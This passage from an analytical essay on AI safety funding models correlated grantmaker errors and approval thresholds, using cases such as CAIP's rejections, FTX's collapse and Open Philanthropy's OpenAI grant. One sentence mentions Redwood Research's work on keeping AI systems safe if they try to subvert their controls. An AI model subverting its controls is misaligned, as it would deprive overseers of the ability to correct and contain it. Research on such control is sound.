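| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

The bottom row is 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges can do better than two independent ones.

Estimating ρ takes care because good judges also agree when they are right. If each score is the true value plus an error, two people's scores will correlate even when their errors do not. When true values vary as much as errors do, the correlation between scores is (1 + ρ)/2, so a score correlation of 0.6 means an error correlation of only 0.2. To separate shared errors from accurate agreement, funders need some estimate of how projects turned out. They could ask outsiders to rate finished projects three years later, subtract these ratings from the original scores, and measure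 the correlation between the remaining errors. This works only if the outsiders do not share the funders' outlook, and it cannot cover projects that never started.

### Five refusals of one advocacy group

The best-documented complaint about a shared outlook in AI safety funding concerns political advocacy. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, ran out of money in 2025. Its head then published a long critique of the field's funders, counting about three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance, even though good policy ideas already lacked people to draft them as bills and press for them. CAIP's head attributed this imbalance to the backgrounds of the grantmakers. People with a research background outnumbered political advocates on the grantmaking teams by about four to one, and none of the AI safety grantmakers at five large funders appeared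 to have made grants at a traditional foundation.

All five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund) turned CAIP down. None gave it a score or a benchmark. One evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted knowing little about Washington and mainly deferring to people who did. If evaluators at other funders consulted the same people, the five refusals would partly reflect those people's views rather than five independent judgments.

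The table shows how much that matters. It compares projects one unit above and one unit below the funders' standard, assuming the two were equally likely at the start.

| | One refusal | Five, independent errors | Five, correlation 0.5 | Five, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the better project meets these refusals | 16% | 0.01% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Chance that the worse project does | 84% | 42% | 59% | 70% |
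| Odds that the project is the worse one | 5 to 1 | 4,200 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 13 to 1 |

Five independent refusals would be close to proof that a project falls short. If the refusals have a correlation of 0.8, together they are only about two and a half times as strong as evidence as a single refusal. They still count against the project, and CAIP's head had an obvious interest in explaining them another way.

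Open Philanthropy explained its rejection most fully. It praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its political skill and did not think its lobbying record was strong enough. It also said several other advocacy groups were doing great work and there were too few donors for all of them. It set an especially high bar for CAIP because CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby freely but offers donors less favourable tax treatment. An evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund likewise said that better US policy groups had applied and there was not enough money for all of them. These replies are consistent with the funders valuing advocacy but thinking CAIP was the wrong group to do it.

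They do not answer the broader complaint about the ratio of research to advocacy. A fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had told CAIP that advocacy as a whole seemed unpromising, and a general belief like that leads to many rejections at once. But the ratio alone cannot show a mistake, because it leaves open how many advocates the field could have used well.

The critique recommends written scoring criteria, which many government programmes and foundations use. One grantmaker objected that applicants would game them, for example by holding many pointless meetings if the criteria rewarded meetings. CAIP's head replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings and overrule the total score when it was misleading. Written criteria would probably reduce accidental differences between grantmakers. But if every funder adopted the same criteria, any flaw in them would lead all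 the funders to make the same mistake, so each funder should write its own.

### A dispute in malaria research

Malaria researchers had a similar argument nearly two decades earlier. In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who led the World Health Organization's malaria programme, sent a memo to its director-general, Margaret Chan. The New York Times reported on it in February 2008. By then the Gates Foundation had put more than $1 billion into malaria, and Kochi warned that its dominance could stifle the diversity of views among scientists. He described many leading researchers as locked into a "cartel" in which each person's funding was tied to the others'. Because they all had an interest in protecting one another's work, he said, it was increasingly hard to get independent reviews of research proposals.

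Kochi's claim bears directly on ρ. In AI safety, too, people who know enough to review a large grant often depend on the same funder, so a panel of ten may provide little independent judgement. Kochi also objected that the foundation was pressing WHO to adopt policies supported by the foundation's own research.

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, disagreed. He said the foundation did not hold scientists captive or second-guess them, and that it encouraged outside review.

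One disputed policy was to give infants preventive doses of a malaria drug at their routine vaccinations. Kochi thought the foundation was pushing it ahead of the evidence. WHO recommended the treatment in 2010 for parts of Africa with enough malaria and little resistance to the drug, so the policy eventually passed the review that Kochi wanted to protect. His warning about reviewers may still have been right, since a dominant funder can weaken the checks on its decisions even when a particular decision is good. WHO had its own staff and formal authority over health policy, and its malaria chief, who did not depend on the foundation for his job, could object. No comparable body reviews the plans of AI safety funders.

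### When a funder leaves

A funder can also cause damage by leaving the field, even if it judges every grant well. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of leaving in any year. An organisation with one funder has a 5% chance of losing its whole budget. With three equal and independent funders, it has a 14% chance of losing at least a third of its budget, but only a 0.7% chance of losing two-thirds or more. The expected loss is 5% of the budget in both cases. Three funders help because most organisations can survive losing a third of their budget, but few can survive losing all of it.

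The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million to several causes, including AI safety. On 10 November its staff resigned together and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

The collapse also hurt organisations that the fund had not supported. Open Philanthropy invited affected organisations to apply, but paused most new commitments in its work on the long-term future while it decided how far to raise its bar for funding. Having two funders therefore gave less protection than it had seemed to, because losing one made it harder to get money from the other. Some recipients also had to give money back, and such claims can cover money a grantee has already spent. Effective Ventures, a charity that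 housed several organisations, returned $26.8 million to the bankruptcy estate in a settlement.

FTX also complicates the case for having a second funder. In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz recalled that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening". Another commenter replied that treating two funders as enough had been a mistake. A third commenter thought that FTX's rapid spending had funded some projects that were bad in themselves and had damaged the reputation of everyone nearby.

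In June 2024 Good Ventures, the dominant funder, announced that it was leaving several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It also said it would not enter new causes in the near term, because working on so many subjects had stretched its leaders too thin. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and acknowledged that it was probably leaving valuable opportunities unfunded. Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy, called this heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk".

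Less than 5% of a large funder's budget can be nearly all of a small field's income. Open Philanthropy had supplied about half of the Wild Animal Initiative's budget and 80 to 90% of the Shrimp Welfare Project's. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation, agreed to fill both gaps until the end of 2026.

New funding took longer to arrive for research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject, but Berger's announcement listed it among those Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Eleven months later, in May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a joint programme by Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund. The Navigation Fund has since handed its part to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.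 On 1 October 2025, over fifteen months after the original announcement, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was open to the subject again and would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. By July 2026 Longview had run another round, described in its *Request for Proposals*.

Other donors responded, and for digital minds they did so before the dominant funder came back. But their money came late and was sometimes short-term. Rethink Priorities, a research group, raised some new money for digital sentience but got no long-term commitments. If replacement money takes eleven months to arrive, r in the loss formula is close to 1 for a group with a year's reserves and close to 0 for one with three months' reserves.

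Moskovitz said in the discussion that money was not the main limit. Each grant also took up his attention, used some of his political influence and caused him stress, and he felt responsible for what grantees did. He would rather forgo some value than keep funding work he lacked conviction in. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, argued that the new policy worked less like a set of priorities than like a blacklist of certain methods and associations. Moskovitz answered that broad exclusions had been necessary because he could not know every grantee and earlier attempts to select more finely had failed.

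Habryka also held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralised funding had become. He said it had declined to fund two projects meant to bring in other donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, and had discouraged him from working on them. Another participant thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn to pay for them, since he was already using them to give his own money. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs, and that Lightspeed was meant to attract donors beyond Tallinn. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that staff might have discouraged this work, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

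### Does a single funder prevent harmful grants?

The argument from the unilateralist's curse favours a single funder because a harmful project then has only one chance of approval. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is a test of how much protection that gives. The grant was worth $30 million over three years and came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's head. Hoffman, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

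Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence over how OpenAI handled safety, and at first it got a substantial share. When OpenAI announced changes to its board in early 2018, Karnofsky was one of four directors. He left the board in 2021.

Critics make two charges against Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The first is that the money sped up a race towards dangerous AI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of about $32 million. The grant, at $10 million a year, was therefore nearly a third of its budget. This argument assumes that each extra $1 million of research buys another small chance of a breakthrough. The second charge is that the grant worked as an endorsement. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's backing more than its money, and later critics added that the grant encouraged talented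 people to work there. Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI's existence drew attention and funds away from work on the long-run problem.

In a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal, but not that OpenAI had been harmful overall. He thought it took the risks more seriously than the company that would otherwise have been in its place. He also distinguished the organisation from the grant, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

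Another defender reviewed the correspondence from the time and saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The defender thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next funds before 2019 or received more from its first donors, who had pledged up to $1 billion. If so, the grant fails one of the tests for the curse, because outside money was plentiful. That reduces the harm critics can attribute to the grant, but not the effect of the endorsement, which other donors could not have supplied.

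The two sides mostly disagree about how much faster AI development they would accept in exchange for more safety. One supporter said that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would easily justify making the race 0.001% faster, though he suspected the true speed-up was much larger. A sceptic thought a speed-up of 0.1% would outweigh the same gain. Nobody has measured the speed-up or the change in OpenAI's focus. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power to alignment research. One participant took this as proof that the grant had been worthwhile, but OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

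Whatever the grant's net effect, no other AI safety funder could have stopped it. A dominant funder gives a harmful project fewer chances of approval, but it can also write much larger cheques alone. If ten funders could each have given $3 million, OpenAI would have needed all ten to raise the same amount. In the model from the previous section, a project worth −1 is approved by at least one of ten independent funders 82% of the time, but almost never by all ten. Having many funders therefore increases the danger from small harmful projects and reduces it for large ones.

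### What a dominant funder does better

A large funder can hire specialists, consult experts under confidentiality and learn from thousands of applications. Suppose this cuts its typical error from 1 to 0.7. It then wrongly rejects 8% of projects worth +1, compared with 16% for an ordinary funder. The rates for wrongly approving projects worth −1 are the same. If there are two ordinary funders and either can fund a project alone, both reject the good project only 2.5% of the time, but at least one approves the harmful project 29% of the time. So a single expert funder does better where harm is the main worry, provided its expertise is real. AI safety funders get little feedback that would show whether it is, because they can't yet count the disasters their grants prevented, as a malaria programme can count infections.

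Scale also lets a funder build up a neglected subject over several years. Coefficient Giving points to its support for Redwood Research, which developed ways to keep AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their controls. The UK AI Security Institute now works on the same problem. A funder with a view of the whole field can also notice problems no one is working on and avoid the occasional waste of two funders unknowingly paying for the same thing. But it relies on its own outlook to decide what counts as a gap, and the overview that helped Coefficient Giving find Redwood did not prevent the delay in technical safety funding.

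A funder can reduce correlated error more directly by diversifying its staff. If all estimates carry equal weight in one decision, ten grantmakers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent judges. Hiring ten more people like them raises the number only to 1.9. If those ten instead work for a second funder, and the correlation between the two organisations' errors is 0.1, the twenty count as 3.1. If the second funder recruits from the same circle and that correlation is 0.4, they count as 2.1. A funder can get part of the gain without splitting up by hiring people with different backgrounds and having them write down their judgements before they talk.

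Hiring grantmakers with diverse views can't protect a funder from every mistake, because the owners of the money decide which subjects it will consider at all. In 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy's staff were willing to explore digital minds, but the owners were not. Only an outside funder can protect against a mistake in the owners' choice of subjects.

Coefficient Giving has tried to bring in such funders. It said in October 2025 that its partnerships team had advised more than 20 donors to AI safety, and that it usually helped them give independently rather than through a central pool. It has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts one for one. Many of its strongest grantees also want no more than a minority of their money to come from any single source, which can have the same effect as a match. If a grantee keeps Good Ventures at or below half of its budget, each new dollar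 from elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. But if a grantee at that limit loses $1 million from a smaller donor, it must replace the money or give up $1 million from Good Ventures as well.

Donors who follow Coefficient's advice still share its mistakes. If twenty of them follow it so closely that their errors have a correlation of 0.9, they count as 1.1 independent judges. Coefficient also refers donors to Longview and AISTOF, which form their own views. A donor who wants to correct Coefficient's blind spots gains more from those referrals than from its recommended grants.

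## Choosing how many approvals a project needs

Independent judges are useful only if a sensible rule turns their opinions into a decision. Funders can set an approval threshold, which requires at least k of n judges to support a project before it gets money, rather than letting any one judge approve it or requiring all of them to agree. Raising k makes funders less likely to fund a harmful project but more likely to reject a good one.

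### Any one judge or every judge

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of organising people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a polyarchy, any one unit can undertake a project by itself, while in a hierarchy every level must approve it. Sah and Stiglitz had market and bureaucratic economies in mind. They note that if one firm rejects an idea, another may take it up, whether or not it is profitable, but an idea that a single bureau rejects stays unused.

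Suppose two units each independently approve a project with probability p. The polyarchy funds it unless both refuse, so the probability of funding is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The hierarchy funds it only if both approve, so the probability is p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the two units disagree, because the polyarchy funds every disputed project and the hierarchy funds none. Since this holds for good and harmful projects alike, the polyarchy makes more wrong approvals and the hierarchy makes more wrong rejections.

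AI safety funding contains both arrangements. The funders form a polyarchy for small grants, since most of them can pay for one alone. But Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has a small hierarchy inside it, because a second person must approve a typical grant.

### Three of five

In a later paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the comparison to any threshold. If each of n judges independently approves a project with probability p, the chance that at least k of them approve it is

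P(k of n) = the sum, from j = k to j = n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges from n. With k = 1, the formula gives the chance that at least one funder backs a project.

Suppose five independent funders each approve a good project with probability 60% and a harmful one with probability 16%. The 16% is the earlier figure for a project worth −1. The 60% is lower than the 84% in the earlier model because real funders also turn down good projects that they lack time to investigate or that do not fit their priorities.

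A good project has a 68% chance of getting at least three approvals. Exactly three funders approve it with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%. Exactly four do so with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 25.9%, and all five with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The same calculation for a harmful project gives 3%.

| Approvals required | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99% | 58% |
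| Two of five | 91% | 18% |
| Three of five | 68% | 3% |
| Four of five | 34% | 0.3% |
| Five of five | 8% | 0.01% |
| A lone funder | 60% | 16% |

A three-out-of-five rule funds more good projects than the lone funder and only a fifth as many harmful ones, because three funders have to make the same mistake for a harmful project to pass. Requiring two approvals is nearly as safe as the lone funder and misses far fewer good projects. Requiring all five approvals stops almost every harmful project but also rejects 92% of the good ones.

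### Raising the threshold with the stakes

Choosing between these rules requires an estimate of how much harm a bad project would do. Suppose that 10% of applications are harmful. Let each good project do one unit of good beyond what the money would have achieved elsewhere, and let each harmful project do H units of harm. Out of 100 applications, 90 are good and 10 are harmful, so the net result is

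Net good = 90 × (share of good projects funded) − 10 × H × (share of harmful projects funded)

For two approvals and H = 10, this is 90 × 0.913 − 100 × 0.183, or about 64 units.

| Approvals required | H = 1 | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | **+83** | +31 | −493 |
| Two of five | +80 | **+64** | −101 |
| Three of five | +61 | +58 | **+30** |
| Four of five | +30 | +30 | +27 |
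| Five of five | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| A lone funder | +52 | +38 | −106 |

If a harmful project does as much damage as a good project does good, requiring one approval is best. If it does ten times as much damage, requiring two approvals is best, and five funders who can each act alone do worse than a single funder. If it does a hundred times as much, requiring three approvals is best, and both a single funder and a two-approval rule do more harm than good.

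Treating each funder's decision as evidence shows where the best threshold changes. Before anyone judges a project, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is good. Each approval multiplies those odds by 0.60/0.16, or 3.75, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.40/0.84, or 0.48. A project with one approval and four refusals therefore has odds of about 1.7 to 1, so funding it makes sense only if H is below 1.7. With two approvals the odds are about 14 to 1, with three about 108 to 1, and with four about 850 to 1. Swapping one refusal for an approval multiplies the odds by nearly eight, so in this example requiring one more approval makes sense for projects that could do about eight times as much damage.

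These limits depend heavily on the share of applications that are harmful. If that share were 30% instead of 10%, three approvals would be best for any H between about 3.5 and 28. So a fund that receives many risky proposals should require more approvals than one that mostly supports students, even if its judges are equally good.

Sah and Stiglitz combine the stakes and the mix of applications in one ratio, the total harm from approving every harmful project divided by the total good from approving every good one. Here the ratio is 10H/90, or H/9. If it equals 1 and judges are as likely to approve a harmful project as to reject a good one, a simple majority is the best rule. If it is below 1 and judges reject good projects more often than they approve harmful ones, as in this example, the best threshold is a bare majority or less.

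They also find that the threshold should rise as the group grows, but by less than the number of people added. With ten funders and H = 10, the best rule is to require four approvals. This funds 95% of good projects and 6% of harmful ones, for a net result of +79 instead of +64. Whether the extra 15 units justify twice as many reviews depends on how valuable reviewers' time is, and experienced grantmakers are scarce in AI safety.

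### A second approval inside each funder

Five funders can require two approvals between them only if they know who else has the application and agree to wait for one another. Each could instead require two of its own staff to approve, as Coefficient Giving does, and then act alone. If the two judge independently, both approve a good project 36% of the time and a harmful one 2.6% of the time. At least one of the five funders then backs 89% of good projects and 12% of harmful ones. At H = 10 the result is +68, slightly better than requiring approval from two of five separate funders, but it takes ten reviewers.

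Colleagues seldom judge independently, though. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's verdict half the time. The five funders then back 96% of good projects but also 39% of harmful ones, and the result falls to +48. That is still better than the +31 from letting one person at each funder decide, so even a weak internal check helps. It would help more if the second reviewer came from outside the team that found the project.

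### When funders copy one another

Copying between funders has a similar effect. Suppose that half the time all five follow a single judgment, perhaps because they ask the same expert, and otherwise they decide independently. When they follow a single judgment, the group is only as accurate as one funder, however many approvals are required. Requiring three of five approvals then passes 64% of good projects, the average of 60% when they copy and 68% when they decide independently. It passes about 10% of harmful projects, the average of 16% and 3%.

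| Approvals required | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Net, H = 1 | Net, H = 10 | Net, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 79% | 37% | **+68** | +34 | −299 |
| Two of five | 76% | 17% | +66 | **+51** | −104 |
| Three of five | 64% | 10% | +57 | +48 | −38 |
| Four of five | 47% | 8% | +41 | +34 | −39 |
| Five of five | 34% | 8% | +30 | +22 | −50 |

Copying weakens the unilateralist's curse. When any one funder can act alone, it lowers the share of harmful projects funded from 58% to 37%. But copying also makes the extra judges less useful. Requiring three approvals stops far fewer harmful projects than it does when funders judge independently, and is only a little better than relying on a lone funder. The effective number of independent judges measures this same loss.

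In the right-hand column, where H = 100, every threshold does more harm than good, so the best policy would be to fund nothing in that category. Even unanimity lets through 8% of harmful projects, because the shared judgment is wrong 16% of the time and applies half the time. Under copying, no threshold is worth using once H exceeds about 60. With independent funders, unanimity is still worthwhile at H = 6,000. So for the most dangerous projects, funders should look for judges who do not share advisers before they require more approvals.

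Besides having judges record their views before they talk, funders can have them vote at the same time. Expert committees advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. In 2007 the agency switched them from voting one after another to voting simultaneously, a change that *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* studies. Simultaneous voting prevents members from following earlier votes, but they can still be influenced by the discussion beforehand or share a mistake from the same briefing.

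### What the model leaves out

The calculations assume that a funder's standards stay the same whatever the threshold, but a funder who knows that two others must also agree may approve more readily. Suppose this raises each funder's approval rate from 60% to 74% for good projects and from 16% to 28% for harmful ones. A three-of-five rule then passes 89% of good projects and 14% of harmful ones. This raises the net result from +58 to +66 at H = 10, but lowers it from +30 to −58 at H = 100. Funders who raise the threshold because a project is dangerous should therefore agree to keep judging it as if each were deciding alone.

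Judges may also have their own motives. A grantmaker who found a project may exaggerate its merits, and one who fears criticism may refuse anything controversial. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* models committees whose members lose reputation if they vote for an innovation that turns out badly. In the standard version of that model, large committees can still combine their members' information well, provided the expected blame is not too great. Only wrong approvals draw this blame, since outsiders rarely learn about a good project that never happened. A high threshold could therefore produce many more wrong rejections than the table suggests.

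The approval rule also affects how long a decision takes. If the five funders read an application one after another and stop as soon as the outcome is certain, the three-approval rule takes four reviews on average. A one-approval rule takes 1.8, because most good projects soon find a supporter, and unanimity takes 2.2, because most projects are soon refused by someone. At two weeks per review, three approvals would take about eight weeks. If all five funders read the application at the same time, the decision takes two weeks but always requires five reviews. Sah and Stiglitz make the same distinction between a hierarchy and a unanimous committee. Both fund the same projects, but the hierarchy takes less effort because a refusal at a lower level ends the process.

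Grants can also be partial. If each supporter pays a fifth of the budget, a project with three supporters gets 60% of what it asked for. With less money, a training programme might run with fewer students, while a security method might still be published in full, but later. Requiring a set number of approvals is a reliable safeguard only if the project cannot start on less money. Otherwise, supporters need to withhold their payments until enough others have agreed.

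The probabilities are also uncertain. If each funder approved harmful projects 30% of the time instead of 16%, a rule requiring three of five approvals would pass 16% of them instead of 3%, about five times as many. Scores given to past applications can help estimate these rates, but the projects that could do the most damage are also the rarest in any such sample. When H might be large and nobody knows the error rates, it makes sense to require more approvals than the central estimate suggests, at least for projects that can wait.

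### Evidence from mutual funds

Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, tested the model on American mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. Mutual funds are unusually easy to study because regulators make them report what they hold, so researchers can see which shares a manager passed over as well as those the manager bought.

The sample covered 609 funds and 153,457 decisions to buy, made between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar identified who made each fund's decisions from descriptions by the research firm Morningstar. In 52 funds, several managers each ran part of the portfolio alone, which is a polyarchy. In 233, several managers decided together, and the other 324 had one manager. Csaszar counted a purchase as a wrong approval if the share then did worse than the average of those the fund might have bought, and counted failing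 to buy a share that beat that average as a wrong rejection. To allow for differences between funds, Csaszar compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 randomly drawn portfolios of the same size.

The funds with independent managers bought an average of 26.1 different shares per quarter, compared with 15.9 for those that decided jointly. They also missed fewer good shares and bought more bad ones. The difference in each type of error was about 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the error and on which other fund features Csaszar controlled for. Funds with one manager fell in between, as the model predicts, but their difference from the jointly managed funds was too small to rule out chance.

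The results go in the predicted directions, but the study is weaker evidence for cause and effect. Nobody assigned the structures at random, and managers who prefer working alone may also choose different shares. If they prefer volatile shares, for example, they could lose more on bad purchases but miss fewer gains. When Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed they decided by consensus, so some funds may be in the wrong group. The sample also contained no rule between one approval and unanimity, so it cannot show whether requiring three approvals out of five works as well in practice as it does in the arithmetic.

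Csaszar also found that the two kinds of error added up to about the same total under every structure, a total no better than chance. Mutual fund managers could barely tell good shares from bad ones. In the model, if judges approve good and harmful projects equally often, both kinds pass at the same rate under every threshold, and changing k only changes how many projects get money. AI safety grantmakers may know more about their applicants than fund managers know about future share prices, but there is little feedback to confirm this.

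For grants, the study supports the prediction that letting individuals act alone produces more wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections, but it doesn't show which is worse. Missing a one-dollar gain costs a mutual fund as much as losing a dollar, so H is roughly 1. A bad purchase also mainly hurts the fund's own investors, who can sell, whereas publishing a dangerous method can hurt people who had no part in the decision.

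### Evidence from venture capital

Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, often let one enthusiastic partner decide. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, asked managing partners at 55 of the largest American firms how they voted, and 35 replied. At the seed stage, when a company is just starting, 60% let a single partner approve an investment whatever the others thought. Another 30% allowed this unless someone vetoed it. The share with a single-partner rule fell to 20% at the next stage, where more firms required a majority or consensus, and fell further for mature companies. Most of the firms invested at every stage, so the same people were changing their rule to suit the investment.

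The reason is that missing one extraordinary company can cost more than backing dozens of failures. Malenko and colleagues examined 8,603 rounds of investment and found that at least three-quarters of the seed rounds returned nothing, while the top 1% returned about 125 times the money invested or more. For later rounds, the top 1% returned about 20 times or more.

In their model, a company's value is the sum of many characteristics, such as its technology, market and team, and each partner can assess only one. When extreme values are common enough, a company with an enormous total usually owes it to a single outstanding characteristic and is ordinary or weak in other respects. Only the partner who sees the outstanding characteristic votes yes, so a majority rule rejects the company.

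In a numerical example, Malenko and colleagues gave a firm five partners and 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returned ten times its cost or more was 55.7% if any one partner could approve an investment alone, 20.2% with a majority rule and 15% with unanimity. These figures come from a model that assumes particular distributions and treats the partners' information as completely independent, which exaggerates the advantage of the single-champion rule. The later version, *Catching outliers*, accepted by the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, likewise concludes that this rule is best only if extreme values are common enough, and that requiring more agreement is better otherwise.

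Two studies of actual start-ups give partial support. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* used data from 67 venture competitions and found that companies the judges disagreed about were more likely to succeed. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, obtained the internal scores of a large start-up accelerator, which invests in young companies and trains their founders. The accelerator chose companies by their average score. Fitzgerald and Ray worked out which companies it would have chosen by their highest single score, then compared the 48 that qualified only by average score with the 63 that qualified only by highest score.

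The companies chosen by average score were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business. Those with one strong supporter later had higher valuations, but that result covers only 79 companies and is statistically weak. The accelerator had invested in the 48 companies chosen by average score and not in the 63 with one strong supporter, so its money and training may explain some of the difference in survival. The higher valuations are harder to explain by the accelerator's help, because it had turned those companies down.

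Fitzgerald and Ray also give a reason to let judges talk to each other. When judges scored written applications alone, they gave scores 8 to 11% higher to companies whose founders shared their gender, ethnicity or university. The same kinds of judges showed no such preference after joint interviews and discussion. Companies picked using scores given after discussion were also less likely to fail, although the accelerator's own investment again makes the comparison less reliable. Discussion can therefore correct individual mistakes as well as spread a shared one. Funders could get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by having judges score independently, discuss the reasons for any large differences, and then score again without seeing one another's final votes.

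The single-champion rule also suits grants with a large possible benefit and little possible harm. A one-year stipend for an unusual researcher resembles a seed investment, since the funder can lose little more than the money and might gain far more. Letting one grantmaker approve it makes sense even if colleagues are unimpressed. The rule is harder to justify if grantmakers overrate their own evidence or promote favourite applicants. Malenko and colleagues find that a single-champion rule does worse than some stricter rule when each partner cares mostly about the characteristic they assessed themselves.

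The venture capital approach works poorly for grants that could do great harm. Venture investors cannot lose more than they invested, but a $300,000 grant can cause damage worth many times that. In an appendix, Malenko and colleagues reverse their model so that the extreme values are losses. Unanimity then becomes the rule that reliably stops the worst projects, because a single partner who notices the fatal flaw can block the project.

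Suppose five experts each assess a different aspect of the security project and vote on that aspect alone. Four see benefits worth +2 each, while the fifth knows how attackers would use the method and sees a loss of 50. The project wins four votes to one, even though its total value is −42. If all the signs were reversed, the project would lose four to one despite a total value of +42. Counting votes fails in both cases because it gives small and large effects equal weight.

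The judges who disagree most strongly may thus have seen either an exceptional opportunity or an exceptional danger. The number of approvals doesn't show which, so funders need to ask them. Firms that let one partner invest unless another objects can respond to both, at least if partners object only to severe dangers. But in the survey, an enthusiastic champion was enough in practice to secure a seed-stage investment at 90% of firms, which suggested to Malenko and colleagues that partners rarely used the veto.

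## Deciding who may block a grant

A funder structure needs a rule for who may block a grant, as well as an approval threshold. A veto is a right to stop a grant that someone else wants to make. Declining to spend one's own money is not a veto, because other funders can still pay.

### Five arrangements, from strongest to weakest

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | What it costs to use | How others can get round it |
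|---|---|---|---|
| Veto for every funder or fund member | Each of them alone | Almost nothing, unless the holder must give reasons | Change the holder's mind, or find money outside the group |
| Block that needs several objectors | Any group of the required size | Little for each objector, but one alone must persuade others | Win back enough objectors to fall below the required number |
| Refusal by the body that processes the grant | That body's managers | Conflict with the funders and evaluators who wanted the grant | Pay the applicant directly, or use another processor |
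| Non-binding opinion | Whoever receives the opinion | A few hours of the adviser's time | Ignore it |
| No blocking | Nobody | Critics can only argue | Nothing to get round |

The Long-Term Future Fund used the strongest arrangement, in which any member could veto any recommended grant. A fund member described it on the Effective Altruism Forum in answer to the question *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. Members noted possible conflicts of interest in the spreadsheet where they voted, and the others decided whether that member should withdraw. The veto added a second protection, since a member who suspected a colleague of favouritism could stop the grant even if nobody else was worried.

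A veto inside one fund binds only that fund. If it blocks a grant to a project worth −1 and the applicant then applies to five other independent funders, the chance that at least one of them funds the project is still 58%. To prevent the harm, the veto would have to cover most of the funders who might consider the project.

The table's ranking also describes formal power, which can differ from power in practice. Formally, a processing body's refusal is weak because the funder can send the money some other way. But a donor without staff may depend on that body to check the applicant, draft a contract and handle a payment abroad. If the donor gives up rather than do this work itself, the refusal has the same effect as a veto.

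### When one objection is enough

Giving every funder a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic funder decides. Suppose nine funders each veto any project they think is harmful. If a project worth +1 looks harmful to each funder 16% of the time, at least one of them will veto it 79% of the time. If any of the nine could instead fund a project alone, a project worth −1 would be funded 79% of the time.

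Veto holders can correct for this by following the principle of conformity. If each of the nine veto holders vetoes only when their estimate is below −1.07, the group blocks the project worth +1 16% of the time, as often as a single funder would reject it, and blocks the project worth −1 more than 99% of the time. If one of the nine goes back to vetoing every project with a negative estimate, the chance of blocking the +1 project rises from 16% to 28%.

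Requiring several objections to block a grant gives similar protection without relying on everyone's restraint. If nine panel members judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so letting a single objection block a grant stops 61% of good projects. Exactly one member objects another 39% of the time, so requiring two objections stops 23%. Exactly two object 17% of the time, so requiring three stops only 5%.

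The table compares how often the panel makes these mistakes with how often it blocks two kinds of harmful project. In the third column, each member independently notices the danger 60% of the time. In the last column, one expert always notices it, while the other eight object only as often as they would to a good project.

| Objections needed | Good projects blocked | Harmful projects blocked, danger visible to most | Harmful projects blocked, danger visible to one expert |
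|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Two | 23% | 99.6% | 57% |
| Three | 5% | 97% | 19% |
| Four | 0.8% | 90% | 4% |

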